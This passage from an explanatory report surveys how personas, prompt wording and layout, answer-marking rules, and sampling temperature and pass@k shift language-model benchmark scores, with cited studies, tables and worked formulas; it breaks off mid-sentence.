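In some other cases a persona helps, but the expertise it describes seems to contribute little. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that LLaMA 3.1 8B gained 8.1 to 12.8 points with each of ten personas. The professor persona helped most, but since all ten helped, most of the gain must come from something they share. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Every persona, related to the task or not, raised the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science. The researchers attribute the gains to the longer prompt.

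Luz de Araujo and colleagues got significant average gains from personas that another model had written for each question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", but no significant gain from a general "expert in math". The narrower persona names the topic of the question, so it may work as a hint. The experiment didn't test the same hint without the role, so it can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the role.

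### Playing a weak pupil or a child

If describing an expert adds little, describing a beginner might still take something away. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked seven models to play a middle-school student who was either strong or weak at maths. The models answered 100 GSM8K questions three times each, at temperature 0.7:

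| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The strong-student persona never raised accuracy by more than 3 points, while the weak-student persona lowered it by up to 29. Several models already scored near the maximum without a persona, but Llama3.1-8B gained 3 points when it could have gained 25.

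These losses required a detailed prompt. In early trials, one sentence about below-average maths performance did not change the output. The final prompt listed the student's difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes, so the lower scores partly measure how well the model followed that instruction. When the researchers also had Claude check whether its answer fitted the character and revise it, Claude's accuracy dropped to 27%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 stayed at 99% throughout.

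Newer models have trouble imitating children too. For *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) collected answers to 750 Norwegian reading questions from 2,359 primary-school pupils. They then gave the questions to models and told them to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may make mistakes. The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. The study didn't test the models without the persona, but the persona can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than 2.6 points, because the maximum score was 100%.

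*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot "unknow" what they have learned, so a simulated novice still reasons like an expert. This fits the result for o1 and the fifth-graders, but not an earlier experiment in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations about what another person would wrongly believe. For example, a boy leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it, and the simulated child has to say where the boy will look. The models gave more correct answers when they played older children, just as real children do better with age.

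The choice of task may explain the difference. Psychologists have written a lot about the age when children stop failing this test, so a model can learn from its training text which wrong answer a three-year-old gives. Probably much less has been written about which questions a fifth-grader would miss on a particular reading test.

### Why personas change style more than accuracy

Turing-test judges relied largely on style and social manner, and they often took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. A prompt can directly ask a model to show these traits. Benchmarks score correct answers, though, and the prompt "You are a lawyer" doesn't supply any legal knowledge.

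If this explanation is correct, a persona should change how a model answers more than whether it answers correctly. o1 is the clearest case. It gave almost exactly the same number of right answers when playing strong students as when playing weak ones, but GPT-4o rated the difference in their reasoning at 2.7 on a scale from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast).

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with more recent models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had assigned the chatbot a role, made a second version of each without the role, and had a language model grade both answers against the same checklist. With the persona, GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points for expert depth and 4.5 for correctness, and Gemini-3-Flash gained 10.5 and 1.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.2 and 4.6. In all eight models, depth changed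 more favorably than correctness. The grading model didn't look anything up, so it may have given some credit for correctness to answers that merely sounded expert.

The same personas lowered every model's score for following explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also found a trade-off across 1,140 open-ended questions. Expert roles did best on requests for advice, but the plain prompt did better where a short explanation was more useful.

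The explanation doesn't easily account for Qwen3-32B's gain, which can't come from added knowledge or tidier answers. A role may help a large model use what it already knows. Zhuang and colleagues propose that this happens when the model correctly understands the role and its field. To support this, they gave Qwen3-4B more detailed personas in subjects where a simple one had lowered its score. The 7% loss in college physics disappeared, but the anatomy score remained 4% below the score without a persona. They had picked these subjects for their poor results, so some recovery was likely with any new wording, and their proposal is still a conjecture.

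Whether a persona helps probably depends as much on the model's default behavior as on its knowledge. A chatbot already answers like a well-informed assistant, so an expert persona requires little change, but it imitates a person poorly until a prompt tells it to stop acting like an assistant. Milička and colleagues argue more generally that what people call a model's capabilities are those of the character it is simulating at the time. If so, a persona should help wherever the default character is wrong for the test, even if the test doesn't involve seeming human. Hu and colleagues found, for example, that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused on one benchmark from 53% to 71%.

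A 37-point rise in win rate is also easier to get than a 37-point rise in accuracy, because a modest change in manner can sway many close choices between two witnesses but doesn't correct wrong answers.

A prompt that wins a Turing test might be a bad one for a maths test, but none of these studies tested the same persona and model on both. The prompt for Dragon, the most successful persona in the public Turing test, includes a brief remark that the character is bad at maths. Senthil Kumar and colleagues' early trials suggest that such a remark may have no effect on the answers. A limit on message length might do more harm. The persona in the three-party test keeps most messages under 30 characters, which leaves no room to write out the two to eight steps that a GSM8K problem takes. A model that reasons before it replies, as o1 does, would probably lose less accuracy.

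## How much do wording and layout change benchmark scores?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that edits as small as adding a colon after "Answer" or replacing "excludes" with "lacks" could move a model's score by tens of points. Unlike an expert persona, these edits give the model no new instruction to act on. The researchers tested much weaker models than today's, and later studies traced a good part of the change in scores to rigid rules for marking the answers.

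### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. A program generated layouts by randomly combining features such as the separator after a label like "Passage" or "Answer", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options. The researchers used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, put one or five solved examples before each question, and kept the same examples for every layout. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

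With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Testing more layouts made very high or low scores more likely to turn up. With 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, had a median of 6 and a maximum of 56.

Some of the largest differences came from a single edit. Each row here is a different task:

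| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4% | 83% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 8% | 64% |
| Remove the space after each double colon | 42% | 62% |
| Label two sentences A and B, not I and II | 36% | 61% |
| Put the labels in lower case, not capitals | 61% | 71% |
| Put the labels in capitals | 37% | 44% |

The first task has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that always picks the same category scores the percentage of items in that category. The model that scored 4% probably kept choosing a rare category, which is a different problem from not understanding the passages.

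Sclar and colleagues chose these examples because they are striking. In a random sample of single edits, 11% moved accuracy by 5 points or more when the researchers scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and 24% did when they required the model's text to begin with the right answer. No layout was good in general, since adding a space helped on one task and removing it helped on another.

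Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, switching to a second layout gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. Each test used 1,000 items, and in three-quarters of these reversals both leads were statistically significant.

### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 39 tasks. Their main experiment used 16 open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and a smaller one used four OpenAI models. They ran each wording on about 100 items.

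The same edit could help one model and hurt another in the same family. In instructions to write a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For GPT-3.5, the effect of adding quotation marks depended on the question. Putting them around the two words in "Compare the length of … Which one is longer?" raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%, but in another question about which word had more letters, they lowered it from 55% to 24%.

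The paraphrases also changed how the models ranked. Mizrahi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one wording and ninth with another.

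T0pp's fall is an extreme case because the researchers picked the two wordings that disagreed most. Each task has roughly 175 wordings, so they had more than 15,000 pairs to choose from. With 100 items per wording, sampling error alone is 4 or 5 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores. The W values are a better guide because they use all the wordings, although sampling error lowers them too.

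### One benchmark, three programs

In 2023, readers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, explained the discrepancy in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The company ran the same models through three programs: the MMLU creators' original code, Stanford's HELM, and the program the leaderboard used, the Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

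| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first with the Harness and third with the other two programs, though the prompts were almost the same. All three programs gave five solved examples. HELM added the word "Question:", while the Harness added both "Question:" and "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject.

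The marking rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model write its answer, so a model got no credit if its most probable next token was not one of those letters, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter followed by the full text of the option.

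The marking rule probably caused most of the gap, since the original code and HELM never differed by more than 3 points, while the Harness differed from them by up to 15. The comparison can't prove this because the Harness also used its own prompt. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original, but developers could still use other methods. In Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), the HELM team complained that developers reported MMLU scores from non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare.

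### When a correct answer counts as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from the marking. They give an example from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The standard rule counts shared words. One of the model's two words appears in the reference, so precision is 1/2, and one of the reference's two words appears in the model's answer, so recall is also 1/2. The score combines them:

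$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

The model gets half credit for a fully correct answer. If another prompt leads it to write "50 years", it gets full credit, and the prompt appears to have improved its understanding of the story.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the correct answer and get no credit. One of the researchers' prompts asks the model to reply with "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. Suppose the scoring program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. A model that follows the instruction would start its reply with "I", so the ranking of the four letters at that point may mean little, and the program doesn't score the letter the model gives a few words later.

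This kind of mismatch would explain what happened to Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90% across twelve prompts. Hua and colleagues then replaced the rule with a judge. They gave another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asked whether the two answers matched. The standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy across the prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be a misprint, because twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

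The rankings became steadier as well. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between two prompts' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The judge seems reliable, since its verdicts agreed closely with those of three students who marked 3,600 of the answers by hand. But a judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave equally stable results.

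Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found much the same with a different design, testing four models on seven question-answering benchmarks in five output formats. For JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, the prompt forbade any surrounding formatting, but Phi-4 still put a code-block marker in front of its answer 85% of the time. The marking program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON answers and marked 0.7% correct. On average, Phi-4's best format beat its worst by 76 points, compared with 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Mehta cut every reply off after 24 tokens, which left little room for extra markers and may have made the gaps larger.

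A company whose software must read the JSON has a real problem with this model, but 0.7% is no measure of what Phi-4 knows.

Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the judge cut the standard deviation of its scores from 14 points to 2. This suggests that better marking would have made some of the early results look steadier too. But Hua's team didn't rerun the tasks that Sclar's or Mizrahi's team had used. In Sclar's experiments, the solved examples showed the model what form of answer to give, so it was less likely to answer in the wrong form. It's therefore unclear how much of the 76-point spread was an artefact of the marking.

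### Steady scores and unsteady answers

Even with careful marking, wording still affects individual answers. The students who checked the judge found that only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all twelve prompts, with 88% for the factual questions in SimpleQA but 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues take these results as a sign that wording has little effect. That is fair for the average score, but the verdict varied with the prompt on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, which matters to anyone who asks one of them.

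The average score can stay about the same even when many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the 2026 study *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall score barely changed.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, put a number on this instability. Let q_i be the share of prompt versions with which the model answers question i correctly. The variance of all the right-or-wrong marks then splits into two parts:

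$$\text{Var} = \text{Var}_i(q_i) + \text{E}_i[q_i(1-q_i)]$$

The first part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from answers that change with the prompt. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with every prompt, 10 wrong with every prompt, and each of the other 10 right with half of the prompts. If exactly five of those 10 are right with each prompt, the score is always 85%. The total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 and the second part is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the prompt accounts for about 20% of the variance even though it never changes the score.

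On real benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues put the prompt's share at more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and at about half for most open models. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these shares are upper limits that also include any changes a second run of the same prompt would have produced.

### Moving a model to first place

Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Search engines use them to find relevant documents. These models don't write answers, so a program misreading their answers can't explain changes in their scores. Many accept a short instruction describing the task. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six such models, all with at most 0.6 billion parameters, on eleven tasks, with about 40 instructions per task.

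They then built leaderboards with different choices of instruction. Each of the six models came first when it got its best instruction on every task and the other five got their worst, including bge-small, which rose from last place. This requires one party to choose the prompts for every model, as a company could when it publishes a comparison of its own product with competitors. On a public leaderboard, developers control only their own prompts. When bge-large got its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it moved from fifth place to third.

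The six models are tiny by current standards. The researchers also picked the best instructions using the same test data that determined the ranking, so part of the gain may be luck. The standard deviation across instructions was usually only 2% to 6% of a model's average score, though it reached 30% to 45% for the bge models on some tasks.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of edit changed the ranking of six open text-generating models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because a swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count. The correlation between the rankings before and after the edit ranged from 0.63 to 0.96.

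A couple of hundred questions are enough for a developer to identify bad prompts but not to choose among the good ones. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on five random samples of questions from GSM8K and MMLU, using three small open models and greedy decoding. With 200 questions per sample, the full rankings of the prompts agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.91. But any two samples had the same best-scoring prompt at most 30% of the time, and for Mistral-7B on MMLU, each of the five samples had a different one.

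### Are newer models steadier?

Comparing the 2023 and 2026 results doesn't answer this, because the models, tasks and scoring rules all changed. Romanou and colleagues tested models of different strength in the same way on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made four kinds of edit: corrupting the text (with typos, missing words or odd spacing), padding the prompt with extra symbols or blank lines, adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing. The table shows how many points each model lost with the worst edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

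| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
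| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. The results for damaged words support this, since all eight models lost between 6 and 10 points. For the other edits, the conclusion overstates the sensitivity of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the smallest average loss of any model, less than a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's.

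GPT-5 fits their conclusion better. It lost 5.7 points to paraphrases, while no open model lost more than 1.2. The researchers ran it with almost no reasoning, which may have made it less steady than in normal use. Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, though. When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that read both text and images notice mistakes in what a user gives them. Across three wordings of the prompt, the scores of three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, varied by at most 2.9 points. Chance alone could produce about that much variation with the benchmark's 300 items.

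*CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems from combinatorics and on rewritten versions of the same problems. Each model's average accuracy was about the same on both versions. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, however, the share of problems solved in both versions was clearly lower than the accuracy on one version, so these models solved some problems in only one version. For GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, the share was only 0.76% lower.

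The logic study is the main counterexample. Its problems describe the order of objects with statements such as "A is in front of B". Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Reversing their wording, as in "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. The reversed statements give the same facts, but this kind of rewording may make the problem itself harder, because a solver may need an extra step to turn "behind" back into "in front of".

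### Why wording matters at all

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. A model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, h, and changes this list from layer to layer. If two prompts with the same meaning have lists that differ by Δh, then for small differences the change in the log probability of an answer y obeys, approximately,

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

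The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to a change in h. Liu and Chu found that a model's layers push the representations of equivalent prompts apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the layers brought equivalent prompts together instead, the model would be safe from rewording.

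A high upper limit permits a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one, so Liu and Chu forced the two lists to be equal at one layer, and the sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although the result was to be expected, since making the inputs to the later layers more alike would probably make the outputs more alike. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each combination of words in a question, such as "lay" with "eggs", raises or lowers the score of the right answer. They then tested whether these contributions change in 50 open models when only the template around the question is different. The contributions changed less in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included solved examples.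 But even when a model kept the same answer, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign or at least doubled or halved. The model may therefore keep its answer because the contributions happen to balance out, which they might not do on a harder question.

Better models seem less sensitive to rephrasing of ordinary, clearly written questions, but larger models are not always less sensitive. Phi-4 is larger than Mistral-7B and was far more sensitive to Mehta's output formats. Sensitivity also looks smaller on easy benchmarks, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to vary. Models remain sensitive when questions are hard enough that they are often unsure of the answer (as on GPQA Diamond), when typos and odd spacing damage the text, and when a rewording changes the steps needed to reach the answer.

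## What do temperature and the number of attempts do to a score?

Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Changing it between 0 and 1 usually shifts the average score by only a few points if the model gets one attempt at each question, but it can shift the score by tens of points if the model gets many attempts and only one has to succeed.

### One attempt per question

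In 2024, Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven found that temperature had no statistically significant effect on how well models solved problems, across the models, prompting techniques and subjects they tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) relied partly on this result to choose temperature 1 for running 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

A test of commercial models gave a similar result. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to find flaws in engineering requirements, which are short statements of what a system must do. The rates of missed flaws and false alarms changed only modestly across five temperatures, and in no consistent direction. The scores could have risen or fallen much further, since even the best Anthropic model typically found only 47% of the flaws that experts had identified.

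The most detailed measurements come from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They ran four open models on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and Hi-ToM (puzzles about what one character thinks another believes). For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. These are the average success rates for a single attempt on LiveCodeBench:

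| Temperature | GPT OSS 20B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 58.5% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 37.2% | 58.3% | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.7 | 40.2% | 57.6% | 17.1% | 5.1% |
| 1.0 | 40.2% | 57.3% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.4% | 56.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.7% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For each model, the researchers left out the problems it almost never solved at any temperature, so the columns cover different sets of problems and aren't comparable with each other.

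Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points between temperatures 0.1 and 1, which fits the earlier null results. Mistral 7B, an older and weaker model, lost 3.5 points, or about a fifth of its score. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 5.8 points. Above 1, all four models got worse, but at very different rates. From 1 to 1.5, GPT OSS 20B lost almost half of its score, while Qwen3-8B lost one point.

The best temperature for a single attempt also depends on the benchmark. GPT OSS 20B did best at 0.9 on the programming problems and at 0.2 on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B did best at 0.1 on programming and at 0.9 on mathematics.

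Greedy decoding can seriously hurt the score of a model that tends to repeat itself. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 reasoning models compressed from 16 bits per weight to 2. These models often fall into loops, repeating the same passage until they run out of tokens.

| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Answers with loops | Answers that hit the token limit | Average length in tokens |
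| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

A likely explanation is that once a passage has repeated a few times, the most probable continuation is another repetition. Greedy decoding always picks it, whereas sampling may pick something else and end the repetition.

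The larger model's 4.4-point gain comes from one run at each temperature, apparently on the 500 problems of MATH-500. That is a difference of 22 problems, which could be luck. The drop in looping answers, from 144 to 90, is much less likely to be luck. Temperature made hardly any difference for the smaller model, which looped on nearly every problem at either temperature.

### Why a flat average can hide movement

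Orly and colleagues plotted each question's chance of a correct answer against temperature, and nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. Some start at 1 at temperature 0 and fall as the temperature rises. The others start at 0, climb to a peak at some positive temperature, and then fall. (The researchers never sampled below 0.075. They inferred the values at exactly 0 by assuming that greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, which is only roughly true in practice.)

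At higher temperatures, the model becomes less reliable on questions with the first kind of curve and starts to solve some with the second kind. The average score stays flat if the losses and gains cancel, as they did for GPT-5-mini on the logic problems.

Many of the curves that start at a score of 0 peak at a temperature just above 0. Most of these curves are for easy questions where the model's most probable line of reasoning contains a mistake, and a little randomness is enough to avoid it.

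At temperature 0, the score on each question is either 0 or 1, so a greedy run can't show whether the model would get a question right 51% or 99% of the time. This is part of Miller's case against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his argument with figures that fit two simple cases.

Take a set of true-or-false questions, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In the first case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the expected score is 1/2 at temperature 1 and also at temperature 0. If the evaluator asks each question K times at temperature 1 and averages the marks, the variance of a question's average mark is

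$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

The 1/12 comes from differences between questions, and the other term comes from the random draws. The total is 1/4 with one run and 1/10 with ten. With greedy decoding, the model always succeeds on questions where p is above 1/2 and always fails where p is below 1/2, so the variance is 1/4 no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test. Temperature 0 therefore gives the same variance as temperature 1 for a single run, but a higher variance when runs are repeated.

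In the second case, high values of p are more common than low ones (p has density 2p), so the expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. Miller treats this difference as a bias, which is right if the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 1. But 3/4 is the correct figure for someone who will use the model with greedy decoding.

### Counting several attempts

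If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its questions. The number of attempts can change which temperature scores higher. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, A and B. At temperature 0, the model always solves A and never solves B. At temperature 1, it solves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1.

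| Attempts | Average at temperature 0 | A at temperature 1 | B at temperature 1 | Average at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 19% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 50% | almost 100% | 65% | 83% |

Temperature 0 scores highest with one attempt, but more attempts don't raise its score because they all give the same answer. Temperature 1 scores highest from the second attempt on.

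Pass@10 has to be calculated for each question before the results are averaged. Applying the formula to the 45% average treats that figure as the model's chance on every question, and gives 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%, when the true pass@10 is 83%.

Orly and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench follow the same pattern as the example, including the switch at two attempts:

| Model and temperature | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
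| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, 0.1 | 17.8% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 1.0 | 14.3% | 21.1% | 46.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 58.5% | 61.5% | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.0 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT OSS 20B, 0.1 | 34.4% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT OSS 20B, 1.0 | 40.2% | 54.5% | 78.7% | 94.2% |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of the average score staying nearly flat while results on individual problems change. Its scores at temperatures 0.1 and 1 differ by 1.2 points with one attempt and by 19 points with 256. At temperature 1, the model must therefore be occasionally solving many problems that it almost never solves at 0.1, and occasionally failing problems that it solves reliably at 0.1.

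The scores in the last column are inflated because the researchers dropped the problems that a model almost never solved. Mistral 7B's 82.1% covers only 359 of the 975 problems in LiveCodeBench. Its score over all 975 would be about 30%.

### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The standard method is to draw n attempts at a question, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

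$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The estimate is therefore the share of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. Each group is a sample of k independent attempts, so the estimate is right on average.

If 2 of 20 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 76%. Estimating p as 2/20 and putting it into the first formula is simpler and gives 65%, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

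For example, suppose p is 1/2 and n and k are both 2, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The model fails both attempts a quarter of the time, succeeds once half of the time, and succeeds twice a quarter of the time. The standard estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these three cases, which averages to 75%. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages to 62.5%. The shortcut is too low because, when one of the two attempts succeeds, it still includes a 25% chance that both failed.

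### What a pass@k score assumes

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k answers is correct. Programmers often can, by running each program against a set of tests, but a person who asks for medical advice ten times and gets ten different answers usually can't.

Pass@k also rewards guessing on multiple-choice questions. Each Hi-ToM question has 15 options, so 16 random guesses include the right one 67% of the time. This probably explains some of the odd results on Hi-ToM, where Qwen3-8B's best temperature was 2.5 for one attempt and 3.0 for 16 or more. Orly and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right less than 30% of the time in a first round, even at its best temperature. On such questions, a nearly random answer may well be right more often than the answer the model prefers. The marking program also took the first valid option mentioned as the answer,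 so an otherwise incoherent response could still be marked correct.

### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

On the other two benchmarks, where guessing matters much less, the best single temperature was as follows:

| Benchmark and model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
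| LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500, Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In six of the eight rows, the best temperature is higher with 1,024 attempts than with one, and in the other two it is the same. On MATH-500, the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off and GPT OSS 20B was made to start its final answer immediately, so models that reason at length first may have different best temperatures.

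Orly and colleagues explain the trend by asking which questions can still change the score. They define a question's hardness as

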